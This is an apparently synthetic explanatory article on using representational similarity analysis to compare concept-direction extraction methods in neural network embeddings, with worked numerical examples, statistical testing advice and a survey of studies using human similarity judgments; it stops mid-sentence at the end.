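# Representational similarity analysis for comparing concept-extraction methods

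## Concept directions, distance matrices and the correlation between them

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a statistical method for comparing two representations of the same items, such as the activity of a brain region and an artificial neural network as both process the same pictures. The analyst measures how far apart the items are in each representation, then correlates the two sets of distances. Neuroscientists introduced RSA in 2008. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, now also use it to compare methods for locating a concept, such as truthfulness or danger, in a network's activity.

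### Embeddings and concept directions

A neural network turns each item it processes (a word, a picture, a computer program) into a list of numbers called the item's embedding, or activation. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this list typically holds several thousand numbers. Geometrically, an embedding is a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A language model produces an embedding at every layer for every token (a word or a fragment of one), so a researcher has to choose which embeddings to use. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe two common choices: the embedding of the last token, which the model computes with access to everything before it, and the average embedding over all tokens of the response. Researchers often don't have to make this choice with image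 models, because these compress a whole picture into one final embedding.

A concept direction is a vector in the same space as the embeddings that an extraction method proposes as the axis along which a concept varies. To find an item's projection onto the direction, one takes the inner product of the item's embedding and the direction, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A statement with a high projection on a truthfulness direction should be truthful. Researchers also add concept directions to a model's activations to change its output, which is called steering. All of this assumes that networks encode concepts along straight lines, which is known as the "linear representation hypothesis". Researchers still debate how universally it holds.

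### What each extraction method optimises

The simplest way to extract a concept direction is the difference in means. The researcher collects embeddings of items that have the concept and of items that lack it, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The two averages lie farther apart along this direction than along any other, but the method does not account for the spread of items within each group.

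A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on embeddings, and its weight vector serves as the concept direction. Logistic regression finds the weights that make the known labels most probable. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, and the concept direction is perpendicular to that boundary. Both methods account for spread, which the difference in means ignores. Suppose an embedding has only two entries. The first equals the concept plus sentence length, and the second equals sentence length alone. If average length is the same in both groups, the difference in means points along the first entry. A probe can separate the groups more cleanly by subtracting the second entry from the first, which cancels length, so its direction leans towards (1, −1). The two directions can be as much as 45 degrees apart and still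 both classify every item correctly.

Ridge regression suits graded data, such as ratings of how dangerous people find each of 21 animals. It minimises the squared error between projection and rating, plus a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. With 21 animals and 4,000 dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors reproduce the ratings exactly, so the penalty determines which direction the regression returns. As the penalty grows, this direction approaches that of the covariance between embedding and rating. For yes-or-no labels, the covariance points the same way as the difference in means. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of concept directions in image models, also reports this equivalence.

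To find the first principal component of paired differences, the researcher pairs each positive item with a negative one, subtracts one embedding from the other, and takes the axis along which the differences vary most. The axis has no natural sign, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose one by majority vote over labelled examples. They also centre the differences before computing the component. If every subtraction is done in the same order, centring removes the average difference, which is the difference in means, and the component describes only how the pairs vary around it.

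Ribeiro and colleagues, who looked for a direction of correctness in programs, describe a trade-off between the principal component and the difference in means. If program length or formatting dominates the contrasts between correct and incorrect programs, the principal component captures that property instead of correctness. The difference in means keeps correctness but mixes it with every other property that differs systematically between the groups. The result therefore depends on how the researcher forms the pairs. In the experiments of Zaigrajew and colleagues, random pairing of face photographs gave principal components that detected facial attributes barely better than chance. Their AUROC, the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive item has the higher projection, averaged 0.56, where chance is 0.5. When each pair instead held the same image with and without a watermark,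 the same method undid the watermark's effect on a classifier better than every method it was compared with.

### Scores, cosines and correlated projections

Researchers usually compare methods by a score such as accuracy, AUROC or a correlation with ratings. Such a score measures how well a method's output matches the labels, and little else. For example, AUROC stays the same however the projections are reshuffled among the positive items. For 39 attributes of face photographs, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that SVM and logistic regression tied at an average AUROC of 0.88. However, the average cosine between each attribute's direction and the nearest direction for another attribute was 0.17 for the SVM and 0.30 for logistic regression, so the SVM kept attributes further apart. The difference in means had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.83, but its average cosine was 0.82, so its direction for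 one attribute was typically close to its direction for another. Removing an attribute's difference-in-means direction from photographs without that attribute lowered accuracy on an unrelated task, telling men from women, by 15.3 points, compared with 0.02 points for the SVM direction.

Another popular comparison is the cosine between two directions for the same concept, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine does not take the items into account. The differences among 21 embeddings span at most 20 dimensions, and the items do not differ along the thousands of remaining dimensions. Adding a component from those remaining dimensions to a direction shifts every item's projection by the same amount, so the spacing of the items stays the same while the cosine with the original direction can fall almost to zero. The cosine also cannot be computed between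 directions from two models whose embeddings have different numbers of dimensions.

Correlating the projections takes the items into account and works across models, but it requires one number per item on each side. It therefore cannot compare a single direction with the full embedding, three directions with ten, or any of these with human judgments about pairs of items.

### From items to pairs of items

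Neuroscientists had faced the same problem earlier. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but nobody knew which unit of a model corresponded to which recorded cell or voxel (the small block of tissue that a brain scanner measures). Comparisons between people, species and kinds of scanner had the same problem. They therefore compared distances between items instead of individual units. They tested this method on pictures of objects, relating scans of two visual areas of the brain to models of widely varying complexity.

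The procedure is short. Take *n* items and two representations, A and B.

1. In A, compute the distance between every pair of items and enter it in a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. This is the distance matrix, or representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). It has zeros on its diagonal, because each item is at distance zero from itself, and it is symmetric, because the distance from cat to dog equals the distance from dog to cat.
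2. Do the same in B, with the items in the same order.
3. From each matrix take the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, which cover every pair once, and write them as a list.
4. Correlate the two lists. The result is the RSA correlation.

With 21 animals, each list has 210 entries whether A describes an animal by one number or by 4,000, so RSA can compare spaces of different dimension. A full matrix is a distance matrix computed from whole embeddings, and a projected matrix is one computed from projections onto one or more concept directions.

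Rotating or shifting a cloud of points leaves all its Euclidean distances unchanged, and enlarging it multiplies them all by the same factor, which does not affect the correlation. Two representations can therefore have an RSA correlation of 1 even if they store the information in quite different coordinates. Lin (2023) cautions in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* that different sets of features can produce the same geometry.

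### Choosing a distance and a coefficient

Three distances are in common use. For two vectors *x* and *y*:

- Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it does not depend on their lengths.
- Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between their entries. It equals the cosine distance after one has subtracted from each vector the mean of its own entries.

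Comparing three vectors with (1, 2, 3) shows how much can hang on the choice:

| Vector | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6), every entry doubled | 3.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (11, 12, 13), ten added to every entry | 17.32 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| (3, 2, 1), order reversed | 2.83 | 0.29 | 2.00 |

The reversed vector is the nearest of the three by Euclidean distance, but by correlation distance it is as far away as a vector can be. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlation distance is the most common choice in neuroscience. It is a sensible choice when the overall level of a brain signal carries no meaning.

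In many language models, all embeddings point in roughly the same direction. Researchers call this property anisotropy and measure it by the mean cosine similarity over all pairs. It makes cosine distances cluster near zero. Subtracting the average embedding from every item spreads these distances out and can change how the pairs rank, but it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. When each item has only a single projection, Euclidean distance works but cosine and correlation distances do not. The Euclidean distance is then the absolute difference between two numbers, while their cosine can only be 1 or −1 and their correlation is undefined.

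The correlation coefficient for comparing the two lists has to be chosen separately. Pearson's correlation assumes that the distances in one matrix are a linear function of those in the other. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, consider that assumption questionable in most cases and recommend coefficients that use only the order of the distances. Spearman's correlation replaces each distance with its rank and applies Pearson's formula. A value of 1 means that both matrices put all pairs in the same order from closest to farthest. Kendall's tau-a is calculated by comparing every two entries in the list. It is the number of comparisons where the matrices agree on the order minus the number where they disagree, divided by the total number of comparisons. It is slow to compute because a list of 210 entries requires 21,945 comparisons.

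Tau-a is slower to compute, but it is worth the extra computation when one of the matrices contains many ties, such as a matrix that records only "same category" or "different category". Nili and colleagues simulated brain responses to 92 images, so that they knew the true geometry, and compared how well several candidate matrices fitted the simulated data. Tau-a ranked the true matrix first, whereas Spearman's correlation ranked two crude category matrices above it by a statistically significant margin. They consider Spearman a good alternative when no candidate predicts ties, and it remains the usual choice.

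### Permutation, bootstrap and noise ceiling

The 210 pairwise distances among 21 animals are not independent, so an RSA correlation of 0.3 is weaker evidence than the same correlation over 210 independent observations. Each animal enters 20 pairs, so if the model places the octopus oddly, 20 distances shift together. The customary 5 per cent significance threshold is a correlation of about 0.14 for 210 independent observations and about 0.43 for 21. The appropriate threshold for a distance matrix depends on the matrices themselves, so it cannot be looked up in a standard table.

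A permutation test, known as the Mantel test, estimates the p-value by simulation. The analyst shuffles the item labels of one matrix, moving rows and columns together so that each animal's distances stay together, and recomputes the correlation. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a correlation at least as high as the original. Shuffling the 210 entries individually would break the dependence between them that makes the ordinary p-value wrong. The test also needs enough items. Six can be arranged in only 720 ways, and Nili and colleagues set their software to require at least 20.

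Passing this test shows little, because it only rejects the hypothesis that the matrices are unrelated. Nili and colleagues call this a very low bar for a model of the brain. The bar is even lower when a projected matrix is compared with the full matrix of the same embeddings, because the two are related by construction. Random directions are a more demanding baseline in that case.

A bootstrap can test whether method A fits better than method B. The analyst draws 21 animals from the original 21 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, then recomputes both RSA correlations and records the difference between them. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference depends on which animals are in the study. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) leave out distances between copies of the same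 animal, because these are zero in every matrix and would create spurious agreement. With that correction, the bootstrap gave a good estimate in their simulations of how much results vary with new items. Nili and colleagues describe the basic bootstrap tests as slightly optimistic, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between methods.

If the comparison involves human subjects, they are also a sample, so one may want to resample people and items together. Schütt and colleagues showed that doing this naively counts the measurement noise three times and makes the test too conservative. They derive a correction from the variances of three separate bootstraps. They also insist on held-out items whenever a model has parameters to fit. Held-out items make sense for concept directions too, because a probe with thousands of weights can reproduce the ratings of the animals it was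 trained on. A projected matrix over those animals will then match the ratings for reasons that have little to do with the model's representation.

The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation a model could reach. Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because people differ from one another and brain scans are noisy. To estimate the ceiling, researchers correlate each subject's distance matrix with the group's average matrix. This gives an upper bound, since the average includes that subject. Correlating each subject's matrix with the average of the others gives a lower bound. An RSA correlation of 0.4 leaves little to explain if the ceiling is 0.45, but a great deal if it is 0.9. When both matrices come from the same network, the ceiling is not below 1, because a network with fixed weights ordinarily returns the same embedding each time it receives the same input.

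### Three comparisons

Interpretability researchers use RSA in three main ways. One is to compare two methods by correlating their projected distance matrices. A high correlation means that both directions space the items similarly, even if the cosine between the directions is low, or undefined because they lie in different spaces.

Correlating a method's projected distance matrix with the full embedding's distance matrix indicates how closely the overall arrangement of the items follows the concept. According to Schütt and colleagues, a linear decoder reveals a single projection of the geometry, while the full matrix captures what is available in any linear projection, provided the noise is equal in all directions. A low correlation does not necessarily count against a direction. For example, danger can be read clearly from a model's embeddings of animals and may still account for few of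 the distances between them, if most of those distances reflect size, habitat or how often the animal's name appears.

The last comparison is with a distance matrix from outside the model. This matrix can come from human data, such as ratings of dissimilarity, how often people confuse two items, or how long they take to tell them apart. A researcher can also write a hypothesis matrix in advance, with small distances between items that a claim groups together and large distances elsewhere. Pohl and colleagues imagine a participant who looks at thirty ripe apples and thirty unripe ones. If the brain responses are similar within each group and different between the groups, they fit a hypothesis matrix for ripeness. But if all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones are green, the hypothesis matrix for colour is identical, so the responses fit it equally well. No coefficient or significance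 test can separate the two hypotheses unless the researcher adds apples that stay green when ripe.

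## A worked example: two directions, one embedding, four items

Four items in a three-dimensional embedding are enough to show that two methods can classify equally well and still imply different geometries. Items A and B have the concept, and C and D lack it. Method 1 uses the concept direction (1, 0, 0), so an item's projection is the first entry of its embedding. Method 2 uses (0, 1, 0), so the projection is the second entry.

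| Item | Has the concept | Embedding | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (1, 7, 0) | 1 | 7 |
| B | yes | (4, 1, 6) | 4 | 1 |
| C | no | (−1, −4, 5) | −1 | −4 |
| D | no | (−7, −1, 0) | −7 | −1 |

With a threshold at zero, both methods classify all four items correctly, and both have an AUROC of 1. Their projections have a Pearson correlation of 0.37. These results alone are consistent with both methods measuring the same thing, one perhaps with more noise than the other.

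### From projections to matrices

The distance between two items under a method is the absolute difference between their projections. A and B are 4 − 1 = 3 apart under method 1 and 7 − 1 = 6 apart under method 2. The ranks run from the closest pair (1) to the farthest (6).

| Pair | Method 1 | Rank | Method 2 | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| AC | 2 | 1 | 11 | 6 | −5 |
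| AD | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| BC | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| BD | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| CD | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

For six entries without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 minus the sum of the squared rank differences divided by 35. The squared differences add up to 58, so the RSA correlation between the two methods is 1 − 58/35 = −0.66. The projections correlate positively, but pairs of items that are close under one method tend to be far apart under the other.

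Most of the disagreement comes from AC and BD. Under method 1, A and C are the closest pair, because their projections of 1 and −1 lie just on either side of the threshold. Method 2 places them farthest apart. B and D are the farthest pair under method 1 and the closest under method 2. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold an item falls, so it is the same for both methods. But the borderline items are A and C under method 1, and B and D under method 2.

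Real probes also differ in this way. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares probes that separate rhetorical questions from information-seeking ones in the embeddings of two language models. On questions from Reddit, the difference in means had nearly the same AUROC as logistic regression, but the Spearman correlation between their projections was only about 0.6 in the middle and late layers, which is also the value for the four items here. Of the questions that either probe ranked in the most rhetorical fifth, only about a quarter were in the top fifth for both.

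### Splitting the full distance

The same calculation works for any number of directions. Let *W* be a matrix whose columns are the concept directions. The projections of an item *x* are then *W*ᵀ*x*, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and the projections of two items *x* and *y* differ by *W*ᵀ(*x* − *y*). The squared length of that difference is the squared projected distance:

(*x* − *y*)ᵀ *WW*ᵀ (*x* − *y*)

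If the directions are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others), *WW*ᵀ keeps the part of *x* − *y* that lies in the subspace they span and drops the rest. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the full squared distance equals the squared projected distance plus the squared length of the dropped part. In the example, this squared length after both methods is the squared difference in the third entry.

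| Pair | Method 1, squared | Method 2, squared | Residual | Full, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 9 | 36 | 36 | 81 |
| AC | 4 | 121 | 25 | 150 |
| AD | 64 | 64 | 0 | 128 |
| BC | 25 | 25 | 1 | 51 |
| BD | 121 | 4 | 36 | 161 |
| CD | 36 | 9 | 25 | 70 |

The RSA correlation with the full matrix is 0.26 for method 1 and 0.09 for method 2. For both methods together, the squared projected distances are 45, 125, 128, 50, 125 and 45. Tied distances get average ranks (1.5 for each 45, 4.5 for each 125), and the correlation is 0.62. Although squared distances add up across perpendicular directions, correlations don't, so one cannot divide the 0.62 between the two methods.

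The third entry alone reaches 0.38, more than either method, even though no threshold on it separates the two groups, because it is 0 for both A, which has the concept, and D, which lacks it. With only six pairs, this ordering is fragile. Pearson's correlation on the squared distances puts the third entry last at 0.30, behind method 1 at 0.51 and method 2 at 0.41. Four items can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few for a permutation test.

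Because the directions enter the formula only through *WW*ᵀ, every orthonormal basis of a subspace gives the same projected matrix. For example, the diagonals (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 span the same plane as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The projections of A and B differ by 3/√2 along one diagonal and 9/√2 along the other, so their squared distance is still 4.5 + 40.5 = 45. RSA can therefore show that two sets of directions span the same subspace, but not which direction within it should be labeled with the concept.

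Flipping the sign of a direction doesn't change its similarity matrix either, since (−*w*)(−*w*)ᵀ = *ww*ᵀ. This is convenient for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary, but it also means a direction for danger and a direction for safety can have identical matrices. If method 1 pointed the wrong way and misclassified all four items, its RSA correlation with any other method would stay the same, so a researcher still has to check the sign against labels.

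### Overlapping directions

Projecting onto directions that are not perpendicular counts their shared part more than once. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine of *c* between them, *WW*ᵀ multiplies squared differences between items by 1 + *c* along the directions' sum and by 1 − *c* along their difference. Zaigrajew and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.82 between a facial attribute's difference in means and its nearest neighbour. At that value, the weights are 1.82 and 0.18, so what the two directions share counts about ten times as much as what distinguishes them.

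Exact duplication is the extreme case. If a researcher enters method 1's direction twice and method 2's once, the squared distances become 54, 129, 192, 75, 246 and 81. The RSA correlation with the full matrix rises from 0.62 to 0.77, although the extra direction added no information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the same effect for entire representations, where scaling or duplicating features changes how much each underlying axis contributes to the similarity. Doubling one direction's length also quadruples its contribution to the squared distance. Linear probes return weight vectors of very different lengths, so one should at least scale them all to length 1 before combining them.

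A more thorough remedy is to replace the directions with an orthonormal basis of the subspace they span. This removes the double counting, but if two directions are nearly identical, the small difference between them becomes a basis direction with full weight, and that difference may be mostly noise. Neither choice is right for every purpose, so a study that compares sets of directions should report which one it used.

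### Traps with few projections

On a single projection, the cosine distance between two items is 0 if their projections have the same sign and 2 if the signs differ. Under both methods in the example, AB and CD get 0 and the other four pairs get 2. The two matrices are therefore identical and their RSA correlation is 1, whereas Euclidean distance gave −0.66. Any two methods that classify perfectly at a threshold of zero will agree perfectly by this measure, so the RSA correlation adds no information beyond their accuracy.

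Correlation distance is undefined for one projection and hardly better with two. Subtracting each item's mean leaves only which of the two projections is larger, so the distance is again either 0 or 2. The second projection is larger for A (7 against 1) and D (−1 against −7), and the first is larger for B and C. Correlation distance therefore puts A and D at distance 0, although only A has the concept and they are the farthest pair by Euclidean distance in the plane of the two methods.

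If one then flips the sign of method 2, the groups become AB and CD, which match the concept exactly. This arbitrary choice of sign completely changes the matrix, which cannot happen with Euclidean distance. More generally, *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) notes that rotating a set of features can alter the correlation distances between items, because these distances depend on the coordinate system.

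Using more projections reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Explaining the Human Visual Brain Challenge 2019* (2019) considers two images, one with all features close to +1 and the other with all features close to −1. Correlation distance subtracts each image's mean, which removes the whole difference between them, so the distance depends only on noise. Appending many features that are always zero brings each image's mean toward zero, and the correlation distance then approaches the cosine distance, which is close to 2 for these images.

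One can keep correlation distance by mapping the projections back to the original coordinates. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) projects a layer's activations onto a few principal components, maps the result back into the original feature space, adds the mean activation, and then computes correlation distances. Each item again has as many entries as the full embedding, so the distances are graded even for one component, but they also depend on the mean activation. Euclidean distance on the projections is simpler, and mapping back doesn't change it when the directions are orthonormal.

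Many analysts standardise each projection, dividing it by its standard deviation across items, before they compute distances, which can cause a less obvious problem. With one direction, this only rescales the distance matrix, but with several it changes the relative distances between items, because a direction along which the items hardly differ now counts as much as one along which they differ widely. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* describes the same effect for whitening, which rescales all principal components to equal variance. Whitening changes the Euclidean distances but preserves the fitted values of a linear regression, so a regression without a penalty would score the same before and after whitening, while RSA correlations could differ greatly.

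### Why matrices correlate less than projections

The four items were chosen to disagree. For a large sample of items, one can calculate what to expect. Suppose that the projections of two methods are jointly normally distributed with a correlation of *r*, and scale them so that differences between items have variance 1. Pick two items at random, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the differences between their projections under the two methods. Since *d*₁ and *d*₂ are also normal with correlation *r*, one can write

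*d*₂ = *r d*₁ + *e*,

where *e* is independent of *d*₁ and has mean zero. Squaring both sides gives

*d*₂² = *r*²*d*₁² + 2*r d*₁*e* + *e*².

Only the first term on the right covaries with *d*₁². The covariance of the two squared distances is therefore *r*² times the variance of *d*₁². Both squared distances have the same variance, so their correlation is *r*².

Ecologists know this result from the Mantel test. Borcard and Legendre (2012), in *Is the Mantel correlogram powerful enough to be useful in ecological analysis?*, report a proof by Dutilleul and colleagues from 2000, which holds only for normally distributed variables. They warn against reading a correlation between distance matrices as a correlation between the variables themselves. If two methods have an RSA correlation of 0.25 on squared distances, their projections may correlate at 0.5. With ordinary Euclidean distances, the same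 projections give a lower Pearson correlation of 0.22. The projections have to correlate at 0.9 to reach an RSA correlation of 0.81 on squared distances.

The rule predicts a correlation of 0.14 (0.37 squared) for the four items, but the actual Pearson correlation between their squared distances is −0.51. A large normal sample could not produce a negative value, because a square is never negative. The strong negative correlation depends on having few items in an unusual arrangement, and is unlikely with real probes that have hundreds of items.

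One variant of RSA gives *r*² for any set of items. The analyst first centres each squared distance matrix by subtracting the row mean and the column mean from every entry and adding the overall mean. For a single direction, each entry is then −2 times the product of two items' projections, each measured from the average over all items. The cosine between two such matrices is exactly *r*², which is 0.14 for the four items. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that this centred version of RSA is identical to linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure in machine learning that compares inner products between items instead of distances. The equivalence doesn't extend to Spearman's correlation, but it makes results about CKA useful for understanding RSA on squared distances.

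### Agreement with the full matrix depends on variance

A similar calculation gives the correlation between a single direction and the full matrix. The principal axes of a set of embeddings are perpendicular directions along which the items' coordinates are uncorrelated. Let *L*ᵢ be the variance along axis *i*. The full squared distance between two items is the sum of their squared differences along all the axes. If the items are normally distributed, the differences along separate axes are independent.

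The squared difference along axis *i* has a variance of 8*L*ᵢ². It covaries only with itself in the sum, so its covariance with the full squared distance is also 8*L*ᵢ². The variance of the full squared distance is 8 times the sum of all *L*ⱼ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the projected matrix for axis *i* and the full matrix:

*L*ᵢ / √(Σ *L*ⱼ²)

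The linear CKA formula in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) reduces to the same ratio when one representation is a single principal axis. In that case, the ratio holds without assuming normality.

Squaring the variances gives high-variance axes a disproportionate influence. In an embedding with one axis of variance 10 and ninety axes of variance 1, the total variance is 100, so the large axis holds 10 per cent of it. The square root in the formula is √(100 + 90) = 13.8, so the large axis correlates with the full matrix at 10/13.8 = 0.73, and each small axis at 0.07. All ninety small axes together hold 90 per cent of the variance but correlate with the full matrix at only √(90/190) = 0.69. After whitening, every axis has the same variance, and the large axis correlates with the new full matrix at 0.10.

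Most concept directions do not coincide with a principal axis. For a general direction, the numerator is the average of the axes' variances, weighted by each axis's share of the projection's variance. A direction with equal weight on all 91 axes gets 10 per cent of its projection's variance from the large axis and 90 per cent from the small ones. The numerator is therefore 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the correlation is 1.9/13.8 = 0.14.

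This calculation doesn't use the labels. Suppose that the embeddings are of animals, that danger varies exactly along one of the small axes, and that the large axis reflects how common the animal's name is. A perfect danger direction has an RSA correlation of 0.07 with the full matrix. Tilting it by 18 degrees towards the large axis lowers its correlation with danger from 1 to 0.69, because name frequency now makes up more than half of the projection's variance. The same tilt raises its RSA correlation with the full matrix to 0.42.

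Agreement with the full matrix thus measures how much of the embedding's variance a direction carries, with extra weight on the largest axes. It does not measure how well the direction captures the concept. This dependence on variance is common to a family of measures that includes CKA. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived a formula for how much CKA falls when a single principal component is replaced with noise of equal variance. The loss grows with the square of the component's variance. By their formula, replacing the large axis in the example would lower CKA from 1 to 0.47, but replacing a small axis would lower it only to 0.995.

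Kornblith and colleagues defend this weighting because networks that start training from different random weights develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignored scale would give the same value to networks that match only in large components and networks that match only in small ones. This is a good argument for using the weighting to compare whole networks, but a much weaker one for using it to test a single concept, because the concept may not lie on a large component.

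Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, show how this can hide a real property. In their simulations, RSA often failed to detect dimensions that contributed little variance to the full matrix. When they split the similarity matrix into separate dimensions and tested each hypothesis against the best-matching one, they detected the true dimensions at considerably higher noise levels. Dilution occurs even without noise. By the formula above, four independent properties of equal variance each correlate with the full matrix at only 0.5.

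### Random directions as the baseline

A correlation with the full matrix is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what correlation a random direction would give. The simplest baseline is to draw a thousand or so random directions in the embedding space, compute the projected matrix for each, and correlate it with the full matrix. In the embedding with 91 axes, half of random directions have a correlation above 0.10, and about one in twenty has a correlation above 0.27. A concept direction with a correlation of 0.25 would be unremarkable in that embedding, even though it would be highly significant in a permutation test with enough items.

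Uniformly random directions can still be too weak a baseline, because extraction methods do not choose directions uniformly. A difference in means between two arbitrary groups of items leans towards the axes along which the items vary most, because chance differences between group averages are largest there. Shuffling the labels in the 91-axis example and recomputing the difference in means gives a median correlation with the full matrix of about 0.29 for a large sample of items. Rerunning the same extraction method on shuffled labels is therefore a stricter baseline than drawing random directions. A concept direction that exceeds this baseline carries more variance than the method would pick up from meaningless labels.

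The baseline also needs the same number of directions as the method under test. Ten of the small axes together reach 0.23, compared with 0.07 for one, even if none of them represents a concept. If ten concept directions match the full matrix better than three do, the researcher should compare the ten with ten random directions and the three with three random directions, treating overlap and length the same way throughout.

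Comparisons between whole networks need a baseline for the same reason. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used the dissimilarity between networks trained from different random seeds as the baseline. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. The change measured by CKA did not exceed the difference between seeds until 97 per cent of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentence sentiment had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where chance is 50.

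A fixed threshold for a good similarity score cannot replace such baselines. Cloos and colleagues gradually adjusted random data to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains, and checked how well a decoder could recover the experimental conditions from it. For one set of recordings, the similarity score at which the decoder performed nearly as well as on the real data ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. This score also varied between recordings for the same measure. In another set, CKA approached its maximum while the decoder still performed worse than on the real recordings.

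## Human similarity judgments as the yardstick: word features and steered language models

When a projected matrix disagrees with the full matrix, the projection may have lost something important, or it may have removed distances irrelevant to the question. A researcher cannot determine which by comparing the two matrices, because their agreement depends mostly on how much variance the directions carry. Human judgments can help. If people rate the similarity of each pair of items, such as a bear and a seal, the researcher can check which matrix is closer to the ratings. Researchers made this comparison with word embeddings in 2019, and since 2025 they have used human similarity judgments to evaluate steered language models.

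### Semantic projection

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, started from a weakness of the word embeddings of the time. These models gave every word one fixed vector, learned from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text, so the distance between two words was a single number for overall similarity. A single number cannot show that dolphins and alligators are similar in size, somewhat different in intelligence and very different in danger.

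They solved this by comparing items along one feature at a time. For size, they took three words for the high end (large, big, huge) and three for the low end (small, little, tiny), subtracted each low word's vector from each high word's vector, and averaged the nine differences. The result is a difference in means with three examples on each side. They then used an animal's projection onto this concept direction to predict its size. The vectors came from GloVe, a 300-dimensional embedding model trained on 42 billion words of web text.

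Both ends of the scale were necessary. The full method reached a median correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, but projecting onto the average of the "high" words alone gave 0.18, and the "low" words alone gave 0. The nine differences for a feature agreed only loosely. Each had an average cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, so a direction built from one pair of antonyms would depend a lot on the choice of pair.

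The median correlation of 0.47 covers 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger or cities by cost. For each combination, about 25 people rated every item on a sliding scale. The correlation was above 0.5 for 25 of the 52, and ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters, since one person's ratings typically correlated at 0.76 with the average of the others. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, confirm that antonyms do not always give a good direction. They got markedly better predictions by combining the antonyms with human ratings of some words, especially for features where the antonyms alone had failed.

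These correlations each score a single feature, with one number per item, so they don't yet describe a geometry. By the squaring rule for large normal samples, projections that correlate with ratings at 0.47 give a distance matrix that correlates with the matrix of rating differences at only 0.22. Grand and colleagues also counted how often the projections put two items in the same order as people did, and found a median of 65 per cent. This measure uses only the sign of each difference, whereas a distance matrix uses only its size. Dividing by the agreement among people, about 73 per cent, they reported a median of 90 per cent of the attainable value. This figure overstates the fit, because guessing already gives 50 per cent. Above that baseline, the projections cover about 15 of the 23 available points, or two thirds.

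The method also works in today's language models. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 directions from ten antonym pairs each, using activations from the inner layers of two Llama models, and projected 360 words onto them. The correlations between these projections and ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The directions overlapped heavily. Three principal components accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variance in the projections, and the first was close to a plain contrast between good and bad. A projected matrix that weighted all 32 directions equally would count that contrast many times. People's ratings overlap in much the same way, so the overlap is not an error of the model, but anyone predicting similarity has to decide how to weight each feature.

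### From twelve features to a similarity matrix

Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, estimated those weights from human data. They chose ten animals and ten vehicles and asked each person to rate the similarity of all 45 pairs within one group on a scale from 1 to 5. After exclusions, they averaged the ratings of 44 people for animals and 49 for vehicles.

As a baseline, they correlated the human ratings with cosine distances between the full embeddings. They did this for several embedding models, including two they had trained only on Wikipedia articles about one domain.

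| Model and training text | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, Wikipedia on nature (70 million words) | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Word2Vec, Wikipedia on transport (50 million) | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Word2Vec, all of Wikipedia (2 billion) | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| GloVe, web pages (42 billion) | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| BERT, Wikipedia and books (3 billion) | 0.42 | 0.67 |

For the same ten animals, the full matrix's match to human similarity judgments ranged from 0.10 to 0.71, depending on the training text. In the models trained on general text, most of the distances between animals reflected something other than what people considered when comparing them.

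To build a better matrix from the same embeddings, Iordan and colleagues proceeded as follows.

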